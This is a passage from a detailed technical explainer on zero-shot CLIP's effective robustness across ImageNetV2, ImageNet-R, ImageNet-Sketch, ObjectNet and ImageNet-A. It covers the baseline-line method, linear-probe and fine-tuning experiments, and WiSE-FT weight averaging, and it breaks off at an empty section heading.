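# Zero-Shot CLIP's Effective Robustness on ImageNet Distribution Shifts

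## ImageNet, its five shifted test sets, and how effective robustness is measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training image classifiers on pictures and their captions from the web. OpenAI researchers introduced it in 2021, and the name now also covers models that other groups later trained the same way. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that CLIP could classify the photographs in ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark, without training on ImageNet's labels. They also reported that CLIP lost far less accuracy on test images from other sources than earlier models that did equally well on ImageNet.

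Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on a shifted test set minus the accuracy that ordinary ImageNet classifiers with the same ImageNet score would reach there. Subtracting this baseline matters because a classifier can do better on new images just by being more accurate overall. Before CLIP, several years of research had produced many robustness techniques but very little effective robustness on natural photographs, so a large value for a model without ImageNet training looked like a departure from earlier results. How much the value means depends on the test sets and the baseline.

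### ImageNet and its accuracy scale

Most robustness research uses the version of ImageNet from a 2012 competition, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog and a wide range of tools, vehicles and household objects. All accuracies below are top-1 accuracies, meaning the share of test images for which the classifier gives the correct class the highest score. In this literature, "ImageNet accuracy" means accuracy on the competition's validation images, which most developers use for testing. These images are in-distribution (ID) for a model trained on ImageNet because they come from the same sources and the same labelling procedure as the training images. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set shares classes with ImageNet but has a different origin.

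Researchers can make an OOD test set synthetically, by adding noise, blur or simulated fog to existing images, or by computing tiny perturbations that mislead a classifier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, reserve the term "natural distribution shift" for test sets of unmodified images. All five sets behind the CLIP result are natural in this sense, including the set of drawings, because its makers collected existing sketches instead of generating them from photographs.

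### The five test sets

Of the five shifted test sets, ImageNetV2 differs least from the original ImageNet. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure that had produced the original validation set. They collected Flickr images uploaded in a similar period, paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge the labels, and sampled a new test set from the images that passed. Although they tried to match the original distribution as closely as possible, small differences in the crowdsourcing had a large effect. According to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, most ImageNet models score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which humans were similarly accurate on both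 sets, so the drop is due to the models, at least in large part, and a perfect classifier should have no gap.

Two of the sets change the medium. ImageNet-R (for "renditions") holds paintings, sculptures, patterns and other artistic versions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch holds black-and-white sketches of objects from all the ImageNet classes. A sketch of a dog keeps the outline but loses the colour and most of the fur texture, so it gives little information to a model that relies on those features.

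ObjectNet consists of photographs of objects in unusual arrangements. Its makers crowdsourced the images and controlled the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint, so a chair may lie on its side on a bed. It has 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's. Some of its labels are doubtful, as Ali Borji pointed out in a reanalysis that Taori and colleagues cite, but he found that a substantial loss of accuracy remained after allowing for this.

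ImageNet-A differs from the other four test sets in that its images were selected using classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded labelled pictures from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and the nature-observation site iNaturalist. They ran the pictures through two ResNet-50 classifiers (ResNet-50 is a widely used neural network with 50 layers) and deleted every image that the networks classified correctly, as well as any image for which either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist, 8,925 (about 11%) remained. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), a further manual pass removed pictures with several objects, and the finished set has 7,500 images in 200 classes. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) explains that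 such filtering is meant to remove easy images, including those that a model can classify correctly from an incidental cue.

Because ImageNet-A was filtered using a ResNet-50, ImageNet-trained models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it (0.5% for 200 classes). Taori and colleagues found that above the ResNet-50's level, ImageNet-A accuracy rises by at least 8 points for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy. They call this bend a "knee" and conclude that adversarial filtering does not necessarily make a harder test, since much of the difficulty is specific to the model used for filtering. This makes robustness on ImageNet-A hard to compare with robustness on other test sets, so Fang and colleagues leave that set out of some of their plots.

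Three of the five sets cover only some of ImageNet's classes, so Taori and colleagues compared accuracy on each of these sets with ID accuracy on validation images of the same classes. They repeated their plots with accuracy on the full validation set and found that restricting the classes did not distort the pattern.

### How CLIP becomes a classifier

Radford and colleagues built their training data by searching public web sources for images whose text contained one of 500,000 query terms, taking at most 20,000 image-text pairs per term, until they had 400 million pairs. The terms included common words from English Wikipedia and all the word senses in WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its classes. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each turn their input into a vector. Each training step processes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes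 the cosine similarity (a measure of how far two vectors point the same way) between every image and every caption in the batch. This gives about 1.07 billion combinations, of which 32,768 are true pairs. The loss function measures how well the model picks out each image's true caption from the batch, does the same for each caption's true image, and averages the two results. Minimising it pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes the others apart.

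After training, the same comparison can classify images into any list of classes. For ImageNet, the text encoder converts 1,000 sentences of the form "a photo of a [class name]", one for each class, into vectors that are stored. The image encoder then converts a new image into a vector, and the predicted class is the one whose text vector is most similar. This classifier is called zero-shot because it uses no labelled images for the task. Mathematically, it is a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, like the last layer of an ordinary network, except that its weights come from text.

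The wording of the sentences affects accuracy, partly because some class names are ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, includes both the bird and the machine called a crane. Radford and colleagues found that the simple template added 1.3 points of ImageNet accuracy over bare class names, and that averaging the vectors from 80 templates added another 3.5. They adapted the wording to individual benchmarks and knew how it affected ImageNet accuracy, so the zero-shot classifier is not wholly independent of ImageNet. Still, choosing among phrases fits a classifier to ImageNet far less than adjusting millions of weights to its 1.28 million labels.

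### The baseline line

Raw OOD accuracy is a poor measure of robustness. Taori and colleagues compare a model that scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one with a model that scores 90% and 76%. The second has higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points under the shift, while the first loses 5. Comparing the drops isn't enough either, because for ordinary models the size of the drop changes with ID accuracy. Measuring robustness therefore requires first knowing how the two accuracies are normally related.

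To find it, they evaluated 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, most of them synthetic, which took about a billion predictions. They divide the models into 78 "standard" ones, trained on the 2012 ImageNet data without special attention to robustness, 86 that use some robustness technique, and 30 trained on substantially more data. These counts add up to 194, leaving ten models unaccounted for. The standard models range from AlexNet, which scores 56.5% on ImageNet, to recent EfficientNets, which score above 80%.

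The standard models fall close to a straight line when their accuracy on a shifted set is plotted against their ImageNet accuracy, provided that both axes use the logit scale. The logit of an accuracy x is ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Equal distances on this scale represent equal ratios of odds, so going from 90% to 95% covers more distance than going from 50% to 55%. The logit scale also keeps the line from running past 0% or 100%, as a straight line in raw percentages eventually would. The fit for ImageNetV2 has an r² of 1.00 to two decimals, so ImageNet accuracy accounts for practically all the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy among standard models. For ObjectNet, r² is 0.95.

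Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the line as a function of the ID accuracy x:

baseline(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

Here expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) reverses the logit and turns the result back into an accuracy, while w and b are the slope and intercept from an ordinary linear regression on the baseline models. In the procedure of Taori and colleagues only the standard models enter the fit. The effective robustness of a model is then:

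effective robustness = OOD accuracy − baseline(ID accuracy)

Suppose w = 1 and b = −0.55, values invented for illustration. A model with 75% ID accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, and logit(0.75) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Adding b gives 0.55, and expit(0.55) is about 63.4%. An ordinary model with 75% ID accuracy should therefore reach 63.4% on the shifted set, and one that reaches 70% there has an effective robustness of +6.6 points. The shift multiplies an ordinary model's odds of a correct answer by e^(−0.55), or about 0.58. The expected drop is 11.6 points for a model at 75% ID accuracy and 8.4 points for one at 85%.

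Effective robustness has a companion, relative robustness, which is the plain change in OOD accuracy that an intervention brings about, whether or not a change in ID accuracy explains it. The same invented line, with model A as the starting point, shows how the two can part ways:

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy expected from the line | Actual OOD accuracy | Effective robustness | Relative robustness against A |
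|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 75% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 0 | – |
| B, same ID accuracy | 75% | 63.4% | 70.0% | +6.6 | +6.6 |
| C, more accurate overall | 85% | 76.6% | 76.0% | −0.6 | +12.6 |
| D, less accurate overall | 65% | 51.7% | 58.0% | +6.3 | −5.4 |

Model C is the best choice if only accuracy on new images matters, but it shows no special robustness, since an ordinary classifier with the same accuracy on the original test set would do as well. Model D is well above the line but less accurate than A on both test sets. Some real models resemble D. On a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, Taori and colleagues found that models hardened against adversarial perturbations averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness. The ResNet-50 models among them averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness. Taori and colleagues argue that a useful technique should have both positive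 effective robustness and positive relative robustness, and they found none with large values of both.

### What the line withstood before CLIP

The 86 models with robustness techniques, which included adversarial training, special data augmentation and architecture changes, stayed close to the line on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, even though many of the techniques worked well on the synthetic shifts they were designed for. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness on adversarial perturbations.

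Training on much more data sometimes raised a model's effective robustness, but only slightly. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images gained about 1.5. The most accurate model tested, which was trained on 300 million additional Google images, gained 1.1 points because its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 predicted by the line. Another network trained on the same Google images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. The amount of data did not alone determine effective robustness, and Taori and colleagues suspected that the diversity or quality of the labels played a part.

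The results are less clear for renditions and sketches, which Taori and colleagues examined in an appendix. On ImageNet-R, models trained on extra data scored as much as 29.1 points above the line. Some models without extra data also rose above it, by smaller amounts. A combination of two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gained 11.2 points, and a network with adversarial training and a denoising component gained 22.7, along with 5.7 points of relative robustness. The claim that no technique beats the baseline thus holds well for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet but poorly for ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues also caution that, for the data-rich models, a billion Instagram images may include many drawings and artworks, though they could not say how many. If so, part of the gain on ImageNet-R comes from training on such pictures, and this possibility applies equally to CLIP's 400 million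 web images.

The linear trend also appears well beyond ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) ran more than 3,000 trained models through over 100,000 evaluations. They found similar straight lines for small-image benchmarks (CIFAR-10 and related datasets), satellite photographs from later years than the training data, wildlife photographs from new camera sites, and a task of estimating the pose of objects in rendered images. They used the probit scale, which replaces the logit with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function and gives nearly the same results. Old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests lay on the same lines as modern networks. For 219 ImageNet models on ImageNetV2, the fit had an R² of 0.996.

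They also found cases where no line appears. In a task of spotting tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new slides. When Gaussian noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of 0.44, which rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. Anyone computing effective robustness therefore has to check that a line exists for the particular pair of test sets, as it clearly does for ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

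Pretraining on other data had mixed effects in their experiments. ImageNet models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stayed on the CIFAR-10 line, but those used on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning formed a different line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. Two zero-shot CLIP models fell between these lines, slightly above the first. A zero-shot classifier can therefore leave the CIFAR-10 line without training on captions, because its training does not favor the ID test set. The formula also assumes we know which test set is ID, but that choice is open to dispute for a model trained on web images, as Shi and colleagues later argued.

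### Why less data moves a model along the line

In two studies, training on a random subset of the data made models less accurate but did not lower their effective robustness. Taori and colleagues trained models on ImageNet reduced by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Accuracy fell on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and every model stayed on the line relating the two. The result was the same when they trained on 500, 250 or 125 of the classes and tested on the 125 classes that all the models shared. Miller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the data, and also varied training time and optimiser settings. In each case the points stayed on one line, with an R² of 0.99.

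The reason is easiest to see in a toy model that Miller and colleagues analyse. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space of d dimensions, centred at +μ and −μ with spread σ. A linear classifier with weight vector θ then has ID accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the normal cumulative curve: the better θ lines up with μ, the higher the accuracy. Now let the distribution shift multiply the centres by α, push them by an amount β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by γ. Working through the same expression for the shifted data gives

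Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The last term measures how far θ happens to point in the direction of the shift. In a space of many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so the term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d and all classifiers end up near a single line of slope α/γ. A smaller random sample gives a θ that lines up less well with μ. That lowers ID accuracy, and OOD accuracy follows at the fixed rate α/γ, because the smaller sample contains no information about Δ that the full one lacked. (The toy line passes through the origin, whereas the fitted lines for real test sets need not.)

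The same equation shows how a model could leave the line. If its training data carried information about Δ, θ could align with the shift and the last term would no longer vanish. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on a different distribution could do this. For instance, a web collection with many sketches would give a model information about the shift from photographs to sketches that no subset of ImageNet's photographs could.

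Fang and colleagues conclude from the subsampling results that the size of CLIP's training set is not the cause of its effective robustness. The inference is reasonable but goes beyond the range of the experiments. In the ImageNet experiments, every subset was smaller than the original 1.28 million images, while CLIP's training set was over 300 times as large as the original. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that extra data might begin to improve robustness only once accuracy on the original distribution is close to its ceiling, a point their subsets never reached.

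## Experiments that train CLIP further on ImageNet labels

A zero-shot classifier does not learn from ImageNet's labels, which lowers its ImageNet accuracy. Radford and colleagues also trained a classifier on the labels to see how much accuracy CLIP would gain and how much of its effective robustness it would keep. They froze the image encoder of their best model, ran the 1.28 million training images through it, and used logistic regression to fit a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to the resulting features. The linear probe has the same form as the zero-shot classifier, but its weights come from labelled photographs instead of text.

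Radford and colleagues preferred the probe to fine-tuning (further training of the whole network) because fine-tuning can adapt the features to each dataset and hide weaknesses in the original training. Freezing the encoder also makes the result easier to interpret, since any change in robustness must come from the last layer.

### The linear probe

The probe reached 85.4% on ImageNet, 9.2 points above the zero-shot classifier and level with the best result of 2018, which belonged to a model trained on Instagram images. Radford and colleagues equate the gain with about three years of progress on the benchmark. Yet average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Their average covers seven natural test sets, the five described earlier and two built from video frames, on which the probe made no significant difference. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*,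 list the original scores on the five sets:

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 | −4.7 |
| ObjectNet | 70.0 | 66.2 | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 | −2.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 | −1.9 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.3 | 71.8 | −1.5 |

The probe also lost its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, even though its accuracy there rose. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fitted a baseline line for this test set with a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896. This line predicts an ImageNetV2 accuracy of 64.2% for a model with zero-shot CLIP's ImageNet score and 75.8% for one with the probe's. Zero-shot CLIP is 5.9 points above the line and the probe 0.1. An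 ordinary model that improved as much on ImageNet would have gained 11.6 points on ImageNetV2, but the probe gained half of that.

On the other four sets the probe misclassified more images than the zero-shot classifier did, so the loss is more serious. One possible reason is that training on ImageNet teaches a classifier patterns that hold only in ImageNet. If, say, most of ImageNet's bananas lay on kitchen counters, logistic regression would give weight to features that respond to counters, which would not help it recognize a drawing of a banana. A zero-shot classifier cannot learn a pattern confined to ImageNet, though it can still rely on misleading patterns that the web data and ImageNet share. Radford and colleagues raised this explanation as a question and wrote that they had no confident answer.

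The zero-shot classifier and the probe used the same image features, so CLIP's effective robustness cannot come from the image encoder alone. Replacing the last layer is enough to remove most of it. How the encoder came to support a robust classifier remains an open question. CLIP differs from ordinary ImageNet models in the size and variety of its training data and in its use of language, and the probe changed neither. Radford and colleagues therefore cautioned that their results do not necessarily mean that supervised training on ImageNet causes the robustness gap.

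### Classifiers fitted to a few images per class

Radford and colleagues also fitted classifiers on frozen features using 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 labelled images per class. With very few images, these classifiers were less accurate on ImageNet than the zero-shot classifier. They had to learn each class from its examples alone, while the zero-shot classifier could use what the text encoder had learned about the meaning of class names. All the few-shot classifiers had more effective robustness than existing ImageNet models, but the advantage shrank as labelled images were added and ImageNet accuracy rose. Only a small advantage remained for the classifier fitted to the full training set.

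The most informative comparison uses 16 images per class (16,000 in total, about 1.25% of the training set). The fitted classifier then matches the zero-shot classifier's accuracy on ImageNet but is less accurate under distribution shift. Because their ImageNet accuracy is equal, this gap does not depend on how the baseline line is fitted. It also shows that robustness can fall before a classifier reaches high ImageNet accuracy. Sixteen images give a noisy estimate of a class, however, so some of the gap may come from that noise rather than from anything specific to ImageNet.

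*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) compared CLIP with other pretrained models at 1, 5 and about 13 images per class. The ImageNet baselines were self-supervised, meaning they had learned from ImageNet's pictures without labels, because a model that had already seen every label would defeat the purpose of a low-shot test. CLIP was more robust than these baselines on the ImageNet shifts. It lost this advantage when labelled data were scarce on two other tasks, identifying animals in camera-trap pictures (iWildCam) and finding tumours in tissue slides (Camelyon). On both, a network with the same architecture, pretrained only on ImageNet with the self-supervised method DINO, beat CLIP on familiar and shifted images, whether or not CLIP was trained further.

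### How effective robustness changes during fine-tuning

Radford and colleagues encouraged the developers of three other large pretrained models to test whether those models were also more robust before fine-tuning on ImageNet. Andreassen and colleagues, at Google, examined one of the three, a family of ResNets called Big Transfer (BiT). The most extensively trained BiT models learned from JFT, an internal Google collection of 300 million images with noisy class labels.

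For the main ImageNet experiments, Andreassen and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a JFT-trained BiT network and trained that layer on ImageNet's labels. After every epoch they measured accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose at first, peaked, and then shrank to zero by the end of training. During the decline, accuracy kept rising on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but ImageNetV2 accuracy rose more slowly than the baseline line predicts. A network trained from random weights never developed significant effective robustness.

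Effective robustness rose and fell in the same way when Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned six ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10, and training the whole network or only its last layer made little difference. The fully trained BiT model still had some effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, where its accuracy levelled off at around 60%. They did not know why these sets behaved differently from ImageNetV2.

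They did not follow CLIP through training in the same way. They plotted only the two endpoints, the zero-shot classifier and the linear probe, and the probe has no effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The evidence that CLIP's advantage fades gradually therefore comes from the few-shot experiments, which vary the number of labelled images instead of the training time.

Andreassen and colleagues also turned BiT into a zero-shot classifier. BiT has no text encoder, so they used an existing hand-made map between JFT's classes and ImageNet's. They scored each ImageNet class by the highest predicted probability among its matching JFT classes. This classifier was about 5 points less accurate on ImageNet than zero-shot CLIP but had as much effective robustness on ImageNetV2. They infer that zero-shot evaluation plays a significant part in CLIP's result.

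BiT learned from class labels, without captions or CLIP's contrastive objective, so neither is necessary for this much effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The comparison does not separate the effect of zero-shot evaluation from that of the training data, because CLIP and BiT had both learned from hundreds of millions of images outside ImageNet. Other experiments in the same study suggest that the data matter too. When BiT models pretrained on random fractions of JFT were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, peak effective robustness rose with the fraction, up to a plateau. A model pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset had about a point less peak effective robustness if it was also trained on ordinary ImageNet before CIFAR-10.

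Models above the line also make different mistakes from ordinary ones. Andreassen and colleagues measured this with dominance probability, the share of images that the less accurate of two models classifies correctly and the more accurate one does not. This share is low among ordinary ImageNet models, so the more accurate model correctly classifies most of the images that the less accurate one does. Pairs that included zero-shot CLIP, or BiT at its peak, had higher values than any pair of ordinary models. Of the 4.8% of ImageNet test images that every ordinary model got wrong, BiT at its peak classified 10% correctly and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. The CLIP probe still had an unusually high dominance probability, even though its effective robustness was close to zero.

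Several attempts to stop the decline in effective robustness failed. In one, Andreassen and colleagues mixed the original training images into fine-tuning to prevent forgetting. A ResNet-18 that moved from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 then kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet instead of 39%, but its effective robustness was no higher. In another, they gradually removed the easy images from fine-tuning, because training only on hard images had produced higher effective robustness at lower accuracy. This had no effect on robustness at the end of training.

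### Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues found a partial remedy in the same year. Their method, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), has two steps. The first is ordinary fine-tuning, which takes CLIP from its zero-shot weights θ₀ to new weights θ₁. The second is a weighted average of the two sets, number by number:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

The mixing coefficient α ranges from 0, which gives the zero-shot model, to 1, which gives the fine-tuned model. The averaged model is a single network of the original size, so it takes no more computation to run than either original model. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the application, because this value gave close to the best result across a range of experiments.

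Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned classifiers is easiest to understand when fine-tuning changes only the last layer. A linear classifier's scores are linear in its weights, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. As an invented example, suppose the zero-shot classifier gives a sketch of a dog a score of 6 for "dog" and 4 for "wolf", while the fine-tuned classifier gives it 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 4, so the combined classifier answers correctly. On an ordinary photograph, the fine-tuned classifier may have the clearer preference, which then decides the combined prediction. This works only if the two classifiers tend to fail on different images, and experiments by Wortsman and colleagues suggest that such complementary predictions are a key property.

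A full network's outputs do not change linearly with its weights, and averaging the weights of two networks usually gives a network no better than a randomly initialised one. Fine-tuned CLIP is an exception because its training started from the zero-shot weights. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the whole straight path between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. They connect this to earlier findings that a straight path of low error can join two networks fine-tuned from the same starting point. The exact shape of the path and its relation to accuracy under shift remained open problems.

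WiSE-FT improved accuracy over earlier methods by 4 to 6 points on the five shifted sets and by 1.6 points on ImageNet. Under shift, it was 1 to 9 points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP. On six further shifts, α = 0.5 gave higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, by between 1.7 points (on CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected test set for CIFAR-10) and 23.2 points (on a set of video frames). It lowered accuracy on the original test sets by at most 0.3 points. The gains extended to models other than CLIP, including a network pretrained on JFT. One set of weights can thus have high accuracy both on ImageNet and under shift, which Andreassen and colleagues had not achieved with their remedies.

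Wortsman and colleagues also examined why ordinary fine-tuning is unreliable. Small changes to the training settings substantially altered the robustness of the resulting CLIP models, and ImageNet accuracy did not indicate which settings were best for the shifted sets. Higher learning rates could raise ImageNet accuracy further while greatly reducing accuracy under shift. Andreassen and colleagues, by contrast, found that learning rates hardly mattered, but they tested a ResNet trained for CIFAR-10 and compared whole training curves rather than finished models.

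*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) describes a different fine-tuning method for CLIP, for which averaging with a middle value of α did not have its usual advantage. The suggested reason is that this method moves the weights out of the region of low error that the zero-shot model shares with most fine-tuned ones. Averaging held up better when labels were scarce. Singh and colleagues found that, of the interventions they tested on iWildCam, only WiSE-FT significantly improved CLIP's robustness with both the full training set and small subsets. On Camelyon, the other interventions often helped with the full data but failed with roughly 3,000 or 15,000 images, and WiSE-FT applied to CLIP was again the exception.

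### Fine-tuning results reported in 2026

Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, give more recent figures for CLIP ViT-B/16 (ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that processes an image in patches), a smaller model than the one in the linear-probe experiment. They include WiSE-FT and three newer methods, but did not test on ObjectNet. Of the newer methods, TPGM and SPD keep the fine-tuned weights close to the original ones, and FLYP ties the image features to text during fine-tuning.

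| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.35 | 61.90 | 77.60 | 48.30 | 50.10 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.30 | 70.60 | 65.60 | 45.10 | 36.60 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.50 | 73.10 | 75.10 | 51.60 | 47.60 |
| FLYP | 82.60 | 73.00 | 71.40 | 49.60 | 48.10 |
| TPGM | 82.85 | 73.50 | 72.80 | 50.20 | 48.50 |
| SPD | 82.40 | 72.80 | 72.10 | 49.80 | 47.90 |

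Ordinary fine-tuning lowers accuracy by 12.0 points on ImageNet-R and 13.5 on ImageNet-A, much larger drops than the linear probe caused in the larger model. WiSE-FT recovers 9.5 of those points on ImageNet-R and 11.0 on ImageNet-A, and it beats the zero-shot model on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch. None of the newer methods is clearly better than WiSE-FT, since they score at most 0.9 points higher on ImageNet-A and at least 2.3 points lower on ImageNet-R.

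Recovering accuracy is easier than recovering effective robustness, because a higher ImageNet score also raises the accuracy that the line predicts. By the ImageNetV2 line of Andreassen and colleagues, effective robustness is 6.4 points for the zero-shot model, 0.2 for the fine-tuned model and 1.2 for the WiSE-FT model, although WiSE-FT is the most accurate of the three on ImageNetV2. This calculation uses ImageNet as the only ID test set, a choice that Shi and colleagues dispute.

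It is unclear whether Chopra and colleagues ran these baselines themselves. They write that all baselines share the same prompts, preprocessing and optimisation schedule, which implies new runs. But nearly every ViT-B/16 figure ends in a zero, as if it had only one decimal place, while the figures for ViT-B/32 (a version of CLIP that divides images into coarser patches) have two. They may have copied the ViT-B/16 figures from earlier papers or rounded their own. If they copied them, differences of a point or less between methods could come from different training recipes.

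The results on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images not used in the fine-tuning, are also odd. After training on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 45.27% to 41.18% for ViT-B/32 but rose from 54.70% to 68.50% for ViT-B/16. The large losses on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are more reliable, since ViT-B/32 also lost 8.0 and 10.2 points on these sets.

For ViT-B/32, WiSE-FT looks like a compromise. It scores 70.20% on ImageNet, against 63.35% for the zero-shot model and 74.86% for the fine-tuned one. It recovers almost all of the accuracy that fine-tuning loses on ImageNet-A, but only 2.9 of the 8.0 points lost on ImageNet-R. The mixing coefficient α may explain this. Chopra and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.38 of their original size and WiSE-FT by 0.08. Averaging should move the weights by α times the fine-tuning distance, so α would be about 0.2, well below the recommended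 0.5, if both figures refer to the same fine-tuned model. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, measured against the same line, is consistent with this explanation, at 6.1 points for the zero-shot model, 3.6 for WiSE-FT and 1.1 for the fine-tuned model.

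## Why the result was read as a new route to robustness

Zero-shot CLIP lay well above the baseline, but CLIP moved back towards it as researchers trained the model on more ImageNet labels. This suggested a general explanation of why image classifiers fail on new photographs, and a way to prevent it.

### The argument from zero-shot to robustness

The explanation has three premises and a conclusion:

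1. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lose accuracy under shift because they rely partly on patterns that hold only in ImageNet.
2. A zero-shot classifier does not train on ImageNet.
3. A model cannot learn patterns that hold only in ImageNet without training on ImageNet.
4. Therefore a zero-shot classifier does not rely on such patterns, and it should sit above the baseline line.

The conclusion depends on comparing models with the same ImageNet accuracy, as effective robustness does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary classifier and a zero-shot classifier both score 76% on ImageNet, but the ordinary one gets 10 of those points from ImageNet-specific patterns, such as a typical background for each class. It loses those 10 points on photographs from another source. The zero-shot classifier reached 76% without these patterns, so its accuracy drops only because the new images are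 harder, which affects both models. If this is right, further training on ImageNet should also raise ImageNet accuracy without an equal gain elsewhere, as happened with the linear probe.

OpenAI's *CLIP*, the January 2021 announcement of the model, compares an ordinary classifier to a student who passes an exam by studying only the questions from past years. The analogy fits fairly well, because ordinary classifiers train on images that the same people collected and labelled in the same way as the test images, though not on the test images themselves. OpenAI called this idea the "cheating hypothesis" and tested it with the linear probe. The probe improved accuracy on ImageNet but not average accuracy under distribution shift, which fits the hypothesis but does not show that it explains the whole robustness deficit of ordinary classifiers.

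### What Radford and colleagues concluded and left open

Radford and colleagues offered the argument as an intuition, then looked for evidence. All their zero-shot models had much more effective robustness than ordinary models. OpenAI reported that they narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift by up to 75%. The gains across the five test sets ranged from 6 to 74 points, according to conference slides by Fang, Wortsman and colleagues, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*.

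Radford and colleagues concluded from these results and the few-shot experiments that high effective robustness seems to come from minimising the training data specific to one distribution, though this reduces accuracy on that distribution. They also recommended that developers pretrain on very large collections without a particular task in mind and evaluate models with zero-shot and few-shot tests on many datasets.

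"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" does not claim to have isolated the cause, since CLIP's training data or its use of language might make a model robust whether or not it is fine-tuned. The paper also warns that a zero-shot model can exploit misleading patterns that its training data share with the test set. For example, if most web pictures captioned "husky" show snow, and most of ImageNet's huskies stand in snow too, a zero-shot classifier may use snow as evidence for a husky. It would then fail on huskies indoors, as a classifier trained on ImageNet would. The argument that zero-shot models avoid misleading patterns therefore applies only to patterns peculiar to ImageNet.

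Zero-shot CLIP also did poorly on handwritten digits. It read 88% of the digits in the MNIST dataset correctly, against 99.75% for humans, and Radford and colleagues gave this as an example of poor generalisation to images that the training data did not cover. They acknowledged that CLIP does little to solve brittle generalisation. They hoped instead that a very large and varied training set would make almost any test image familiar, an assumption they called naive.

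The 2021 paper contains two explanations of CLIP's robustness. CLIP may do well on sketches because it did not learn patterns specific to ImageNet's photographs, or because its training data included many sketches. If the first explanation is right, developers should avoid fitting a model to any one benchmark. If the second is right, they should train on the kinds of images the model will be used on. CLIP had both advantages, so its results could not separate their effects.

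### Why the explanation caught on

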